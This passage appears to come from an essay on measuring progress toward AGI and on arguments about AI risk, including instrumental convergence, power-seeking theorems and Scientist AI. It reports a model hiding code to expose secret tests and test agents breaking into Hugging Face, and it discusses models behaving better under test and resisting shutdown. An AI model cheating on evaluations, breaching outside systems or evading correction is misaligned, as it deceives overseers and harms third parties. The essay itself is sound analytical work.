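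The foundation still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The format has been public since March, so companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

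### Long jobs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR measures length because models seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for a single step.

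By spring 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy to give a precise horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it had few tasks of 16 hours or more. If a suite had only five such tasks, completing three instead of two would raise the success rate on them from 40 to 60 per cent, so one lucky run could move the estimated horizon from below the length of those tasks to above it.

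Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon harder to measure, because the result depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated such attempts. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. But the models did poorly where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America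 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A system that completes half of all week-long tasks should succeed on far more than 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

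In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the lengths estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest is probably real, because work inside a company involves vague requests and faulty tools that a benchmark's designers remove.

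GDPx, a test of professional work published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its tasks take up to eight hours and cover eleven fields, such as finance, biology and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks and Astra completed 9.6 per cent. No model completed any of the legal tasks. Safety filters lowered both models' scores, and Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened are left out.

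### A profile of abilities

A single score can hide the fact that a system entirely lacks some ability. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests, and gave each a maximum of 10 per cent:

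| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Astra would presumably score higher than GPT-5 on new problems. But a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, even though a person unable to form new memories could hold hardly any job. Fares Fourati made this objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and rescored the same results with averages that penalise very weak abilities, which lowered GPT-5's total from 57 to about 24 per cent. The equal weights are also a choice, since nothing in the psychological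 theory implies that speed matters as much to an AGI as mathematics.

### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, so they don't change as it works, whereas an employee after a year in a job knows the customers and remembers which shortcuts went wrong. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this as a main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions, and said nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

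The best evidence against Patel's view is that models can learn a lot without changing their weights. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out what the controls did, recorded the rules in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan later moves. But the games are short and their rules fit in a few lines of notes, whereas much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down.

Developers can also train a model further on records of its work, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Companies partly avoid it by releasing a new model every few months, which keeps the model's general knowledge fairly current but does not teach it how a particular office works.

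### Long-term memory

Memory is a separate requirement from learning a skill, since someone can remember a meeting without getting better at meetings. Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest claim that memory is missing, giving both models a score of zero. They describe long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, as a workaround that hides the lack of memory.

The experiments with harnesses support both sides. They show how badly a model does when it forgets, but also that ordinary engineering can fix much of the problem, since OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score without retraining it. Methods that work for a game may still fail in a job that lasts years. A model doing the work of an employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would fill a 750,000-word context window in under eight weeks. It would then have to rely on summaries or search its old files, and it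 can only search for what it has some reason to look for.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks the most serious gap in present systems is in understanding how the world responds to actions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A person uses one to plan a route across a crowded room without trying every route first.

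He says that predicting text is relatively easy because the number of possible next words is finite. Nobody can assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video. In his view, attempts to cut video into small squares and predict them like words do not work very well because most of the detail is unpredictable. Infants learn at around eight to ten months that unsupported objects fall, partly by throwing toys off a high chair and watching.

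ARC Prize's analysis found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of objects and rules, and could write software to simulate them. In a maze game with moving guards, it modelled their patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, and it counts against his claim that a language model must be trained for every situation it may meet. But a grid with fixed rules is far simpler than a kitchen. How much that difference matters depends on the definition of AGI, since the DeepMind scale leaves out physical work.

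### Learning from little data

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, but they also take in a great deal of data through their eyes. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, some 300,000 times as much if a token counts as roughly a word. Many critics infer that the networks learn in an inferior way, but a calculation by LeCun himself gives a reason to be careful with this comparison. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or some 10¹⁴ bytes in all. DeepSeek's text is about the same size, at four bytes a token.

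Astra also learns the rules of a new game in fewer actions than most people need. It learns efficiently within a task, though its training was very inefficient. Whether that is enough depends on the job. A company can justify using a vast amount of data to teach a model bookkeeping, because it trains the model once and then runs many copies. That much data doesn't exist for a disease that appeared last week or a line of research with three published results. Inefficient learning therefore counts heavily against a claim to AGI in ARC Prize's sense, and somewhat less against one in OpenAI's economic sense.

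### Reliability

LeCun objects that developers correct a model's mistakes on common questions, but the possible questions are endless, so sooner or later somebody asks one that the training did not cover and a seemingly brilliant system gives a foolish answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a related fault in the successor that OpenAI released in November 2026. It solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

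A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. Ord showed in 2025 how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer requires a higher success rate. If a job is equally likely to go wrong in every minute, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 35 minutes. The actual drop may be steeper. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

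However, reliability may be a matter of degree rather than a missing component. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with 80 per cent reliability, their 80 per cent horizon, has also grown exponentially. OpenAI's success rates on its own tasks rose steeply in seven months. Naam replies that OpenAI's real horizon at 80 per cent grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend.

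### LeCun's rival design

LeCun proposed a complete alternative with six parts in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The most developed example in his published work from Meta is V-JEPA 2, a video model, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces its results. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, named after the term he prefers to AGI.

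| Part | What it does | What V-JEPA 2 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor data into an abstract description of the present state | An encoder trained on over a million hours of video |
| World model | Predicts the state that would follow an action | Predictions for a robot arm, learned from under 62 hours of robot video |
| Cost | Scores how undesirable a state is, using built-in drives and a learned estimate of future cost | Only a measure of distance from a picture of the goal |
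| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | A search over the arm's next movements |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states | No separate memory |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to the task at hand | Nothing |

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. During training, an encoder turns a video into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for a hidden part of the video. Because the second network predicts these numbers instead of pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume and ignores the positions of individual molecules. The main danger is "collapse", in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every video, making every prediction correct even though the system has learned nothing. The training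 method has to prevent this.

To move a cup, the robot receives a picture of the cup in its new place. It predicts the results of various movements and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The researchers tested this in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, and the robot arms picked up and placed objects without any training for that task. This is a success for the central idea, although the task is simple enough for a toddler.

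LeCun also wants layers of world models, with the higher ones making less detailed predictions over longer periods, as a traveller plans a trip to Paris without planning each footstep. V-JEPA 2 has no such layers. He says such systems would be controllable and safe by design because they would act only to meet objectives set by people. But someone would have to specify the right objective in terms of the machine's own learned description of the world, which is the difficulty Soares raised with his diamond-making computer.

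The design describes more of the system's structure than the recipe for a language model does, but it is not a specification, because training has to produce the contents of the encoder and the world model. If the design succeeded, engineers would know what each part was for but not in detail how it worked.

### Arrived, near, or in need of new ideas

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in Nature in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that AGI already exists. People infer general intelligence in one another from a wide range of competent behaviour, without inspecting anyone's brain or expecting anyone to be perfect or good at everything. Consistency, they argued, requires the same conclusion about a machine that shows similar breadth. Their evidence includes a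 2025 Turing test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

This is a good argument against moving the standard whenever a machine meets it. It works less well if AGI means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work, because a short conversation doesn't show whether someone can do a job for a year. Individual people also have gaps in their abilities, but together they can do all of this work, and almost all of them can form memories and learn on the job.

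OpenAI's Brockman made a weaker claim when he launched Astra. He expects people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, bears on the economic test in the company's charter, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

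Others think known methods will soon produce artificial general intelligence because AI is speeding up AI research. METR studied Anthropic's internal research data for eleven weeks and concluded in November that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its researchers attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away.

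Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. A faster rise on an index also does not show that the index measures the missing abilities.

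In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun agrees, and expects that a few conceptual breakthroughs are needed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also agrees, and has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

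The survey is weaker evidence than it was, because developers have since changed their methods as well as the scale. They train models much more by reinforcement learning on long tasks and give them tools. When Astra writes a program to search a maze and then relies on the result, it does something close to what Marcus recommended, although no engineer designed that combination for the game.

The second and third positions are also more compatible than they look. LeCun may be right that an idea is missing, and AI that makes researchers twice as productive may help them find it sooner. His opponents' position depends on the stronger assumption that AI can continue the search without people. METR's finding that models cannot yet design a useful evaluation is evidence against that assumption for now, since choosing what to test next is a large part of research.

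### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters who talk about AGI are often predicting different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test and hard question and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
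| Ord | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates come from the site's July 2026 question list. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 the second, so the four-year gap between the dates probably comes more from the different definitions than from differences between the two groups. One definition adds a substantial requirement, a robot that can assemble a model car.

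In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the forecast gives an even chance that it will be by 2050, so the implied overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other questions, differ from the experts by only three years when both use the same definition.

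The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. In the survey that Yudkowsky cited, the median estimates for when machines would do every task and when they would do every occupation were 77 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. Part of the spread in forecasts therefore reflects how people respond to a question rather than what they believe about machines.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the automation of coding and AI research as separate milestones. According to Naam, the original scenario had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months, which has not happened by METR's measurements, and the project has since revised its dates. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* nevertheless reports that Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, told an interviewer in November that he was very worried humanity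 could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Lifland was expressing a fear rather than giving a middle estimate for AGI, so his remark does not belong in the same table as such estimates.

Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts, because how much they matter depends on the speed of progress. If AI takes over its own development in 2027, it may meet every definition in the table within a few years, so the choice of definition would hardly affect the date. If people must find several missing parts one after another, decades could separate a machine that passes the tests from one that outdoes the best professionals. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 may well mean different machines, but they probably also disagree about whether AI will find the missing parts by itself.

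## What can be known about a dangerous system before its design is known

Developers may still have to invent some parts of an AGI, and nobody can describe those parts in advance. LeCun therefore thinks it is too early to worry about making such a machine safe, and explains why by comparing AI to the jet engine.

### The turbojet argument

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun, at a press event in Paris that June, likened fears about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet by then, he said, yet engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

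1. Engineers make a machine safe by refining a particular design.
2. Nobody has a design for human-level AI.
3. So nobody can make human-level AI safe yet, and worrying about its safety is premature.

LeCun expects the work of refining AI for safety to come later. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, whereas nobody has even a good design for a superintelligent AI. A slide quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* sets the comparison in 1920 and predicts that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did.

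The premise about engineering is only partly true. Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in 1937. A safety engineer who knew only the general idea in 1930 could not have said which alloy would survive the heat or how often to inspect the blades. But she could have said that any engine may stop in flight, so an aircraft needs a second engine or the ability to glide to a landing. She could also have warned that a fast-spinning wheel may burst and throw out pieces of metal, as steam turbines had already done. Regulators now require the casing of a jet engine to contain a broken blade, a requirement that follows from what the engine does, although how thick the casing must be depends on the design.

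The history of jet airliners also partly supports LeCun. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Engineers had known since the nineteenth century that metal weakens under repeated stress, but investigators had to test a Comet in a water tank to learn where its cabin cracked.

However, trial and error killed thousands of passengers, according to a note TIME's editors added to the interview. Those passengers had at least chosen to fly, and other people survived to learn from each crash. An AI that escaped human control could harm people who never chose to use it, and in the worst case would leave nobody alive to make the next version safer.

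LeCun answers that it would be stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He is right, and testing would be enough if small failures in weak systems always gave warning of large ones in strong systems. But unlike a jet engine, an AI that can tell when people are testing it might behave better during the test.

He also said in Paris that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". That works only if somebody discovers the danger before the system is in use and every developer able to build it holds back. Early safety research is largely an attempt to discover the danger in time. If that research takes longer than the time between a design and its first use, it has to begin before the design exists.

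The lack of a design is also not very reassuring, because training can produce a working system without a design specification, whereas a turbojet had to be designed before it could run. People who wait for a specification may still be waiting after the system is running. LeCun himself has not waited for a finished design to think about safety. He told TIME that he had thought about the problem for years, and that he would hard-wire objectives that a system cannot violate, much as legislators write laws for people.

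### Harm without malice

LeCun had made a related argument in a 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. He wrote that a robot takeover would require an AGI designed to be malevolent and many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser (2016), a former executive director of MIRI, agreed in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that any such danger was probably decades away, but said he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent AI. The worry, he wrote, was that an AI would do harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

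Muehlhauser quoted Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system controls, the system will often set the rest to extreme values. Suppose a program divides ten hectares between wheat, which its objective counts, and woodland, which it does not. The highest score comes from ten hectares of wheat and no woodland, even though the objective does not penalize woodland.

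Predicting this result doesn't require knowing how the program works. Muehlhauser wrote seven years before LeCun's remarks in Paris, but his reply applies to them too, because some failures follow from an incomplete objective regardless of the system's design. How incomplete the objective will be, and how hard the system will pursue it, depend on the particular system.

### Three properties of a dangerous system

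The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to describe a dangerous AI entirely by what it can do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives it three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
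- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "What would happen if people tried to turn me off?" about as well as a person could, and would use the answers in its plans. An agentic planner uses plans to choose its own outputs, so writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough to make a language model one. A system that can only answer questions still qualifies if it chooses its answers in pursuit of an objective.

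Carlsmith makes no assumption about the system's algorithm. The system need not be an AGI, contain an explicit formula for its goal, learn after deployment or modify itself. He deliberately set a low threshold for capability, and warns that some systems above it would not be very threatening. The three properties are therefore better for deciding which systems need close examination than for predicting a catastrophe.

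In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He is most concerned about systems that seek power because, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, they would work against attempts to correct them. They could, for example, hide their faults.

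### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) offers three ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligent agent before it exists. If the designers are competent, the agent will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. If neither applies, people can still predict some of its behaviour by asking which steps would help with almost any goal.

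Bostrom's list of such steps includes staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. His term for the idea that many agents will take these steps is "instrumental convergence". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had proposed something similar in 2008, describing "basic drives" that advanced AI would have unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because most people fill in their tax returns, which helps them avoid trouble whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

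LeCun told TIME that orangutans are intelligent but have no desire to dominate, because that desire belongs to social species with hierarchies. He has also said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell has a good answer to this argument. He says a machine needs no such instinct to resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from achieving whatever objective it has. Similarly, a hungry orangutan will defend a fruit tree even if it has no desire to dominate.

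Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into a theorem. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, in which case it stays off forever, or it can stay on and later settle in either of two rooms, A and B. It earns a reward in each period that depends only on where it is, and it cares about its average reward in the long run. Now take the rewards 3, 1 and 0 and assign them to the three final states in every possible way:

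| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Switch off |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. Any three different rewards would give the same count. If the agent could settle in 99 rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

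Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the best result it can obtain from where it is, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two rooms has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose the best of *n* rooms has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1). They also prove, for much more complicated worlds, that when one set of possible outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

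They apply this to Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost can die at once or move away and reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most ways of rewarding the outcomes therefore favour moving away, even though few of those ways resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem applies only to a finite world and an agent that always makes the best possible choice, which trained systems seldom do. Turner later extended the theory to learned behaviour in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which is much closer to what people fear.

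### What the critics of convergence show

A thing can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

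Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and give itself more choices later, but he finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The tendencies can conflict, because a choice that opens up more options may also be less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular case. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the tendency to keep the same desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

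In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts as promotion, finding a penny promotes almost every goal, but we can predict almost nothing about behaviour from that.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more damaging objection to the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states in the example above, ten of the twelve final states would be harmless, and entering Dreamland would be best for 83 per cent of the arrangements of rewards. Either engineers could remove the danger by adding harmless states, or a clever agent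 would treat all of Dreamland much like being off. The second is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Training does not pick rewards at random. Thorstad points out that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to probabilities, although it refutes the claim that only human-like instincts could make a machine avoid shutdown.

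A system could also want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says he would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

Thorstad expects advanced AI to have comparable restraints because language models understand what people want. Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. But this tests a model's answers in a conversation, and is much weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a long task when breaking a rule would improve its score.

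The criticisms are compatible with a narrower prediction. An agent is likely to resist shutdown or gather resources if its objective extends far enough into the future, it understands that these steps would help, and nothing else it values outweighs the benefit. Testers can check each condition without knowing how the agent works, for example by giving it a long task and an opportunity to disable its off switch. They can also reduce the danger by setting short tasks with definite endings, like delivering the milk.

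### Danger without generality

An AI could do serious harm without being able to do most intellectual work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that human-level AI is not even necessary for an existential risk. They call a system "prepotent" if using it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop or reverse the change. They name three abilities that might each be enough:

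- **Technological autonomy.** The system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers.
- **Replication speed.** It copies itself and uses up resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- **Social acumen.** It manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources.

Their best illustration is a virus, which can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself by solving only one specialised problem, getting past the immune system. The comparison is limited because a virus takes over cells that already contain the machinery for copying it. A computer program can similarly copy itself onto other people's computers, but it cannot consume the Earth's resources without mines, factories and power stations. Technological autonomy is also hardly a narrow ability, because a system that outdid all the world's scientists would probably meet most definitions of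 AGI. Critch and Krueger show that an existential risk doesn't logically require generality, but not how likely such a risk is without it.

A biological design tool is the clearest case of a narrow system that could do great harm. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers hoped that similar ones could treat bacterial infections. But a comparable tool could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The tool would have neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness, so a person would have to intend the harm and do the laboratory work.

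OpenAI described a dangerous hacking ability by its function more than a year before it released GPT-6 Astra. The April 2025 version of its safety framework defined the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities as, roughly, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A hacking agent needs less human help because it can plan and act over many steps. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It used that level to decide who may have the model's full cyber abilities, and the decision did not depend on whether Astra counts as an AGI.

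In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test scored them, as METR reported in August. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the breach does not show that agents with other tasks would do the same. But the test did not call for an attack on an outside company. The agents seem to have used the break-in as a means to understand the scoring better, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The breach also weakens Thorstad's argument that language models understand people too well to pursue a badly specified goal to harmful lengths. However, nothing in METR's explanation suggests that the agents wanted to dominate anyone or keep power. LeCun could fairly say that developers learned from this failure while it was still small, although the harm fell partly on another company.

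Critch and Krueger's example of social acumen is the Holocaust, which they say one person's speeches and writings did much to bring about. That person also had a party, an army and a state, so the example does not show how much harm a machine could do through persuasion alone. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. A system can therefore mislead people without planning to, because its training rewarded changing their minds. Rival persuaders and people's existing loyalties would limit the effect. A system that could persuade people on any subject would need broad knowledge, so it would be less narrow than a tool for designing viruses.

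Some defences against each kind of system would work whatever its design:

| System | What people have to supply | Defences that do not depend on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | A harmful intention, laboratory skill and materials | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease outbreaks, preparing vaccines |
| Hacking agent | A task and access to a network | Repairing software flaws, isolating test systems, monitoring what agents do |
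| Persuasive system | An audience | Telling people when they are talking to a machine, limiting automated accounts |

Generality increases the danger because it removes some of these obstacles. A general agent could plan an attack, learn whatever skills it lacked, and persuade or pay people to do the physical work. A narrow tool depends on someone who already wants to do harm and can do the rest of the work.

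### Where the design matters

Two systems with the same knowledge can be dangerous in different ways. In 2025, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world but have no goals in it. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes two main parts of the system. One generates theories that might explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer instead of relying on a single theory.

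A chemist could ask a Scientist AI how likely a new compound is to damage the liver. Developers could also use it to supervise an ordinary agent. The agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the design worked, the system could have expert knowledge of hacking and power without agentic planning, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown. A malicious user could still ask it dangerous questions, so it would need some of the same controls as a biological design tool.

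One objection to Bengio's design is that companies want agents. Carlsmith points out that many valuable tasks seem to require planning and awareness of the wider world, and that training a planner may be the most efficient way to build a system that performs them. He adds that companies might still choose other systems, because tasks such as translation and classifying proteins do not seem to need agentic planning, and because the danger of such planning may encourage safer designs. But a few lines of code would turn a good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio's design therefore protects people only if its owners control how others use it.

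The training might also produce a planner by accident. A system that learns to give accurate answers could learn to choose answers that make its predictions come true, for example by forecasting a bank failure that frightens depositors into withdrawing their money. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by training the system to estimate probabilities rather than rewarding it for the effects of its answers. But as with AIXI, those probabilities can't be calculated exactly for any realistic model of the world. The system would have to approximate them, and its errors could be hardest to detect in unfamiliar situations, where a reliable warning would matter most.

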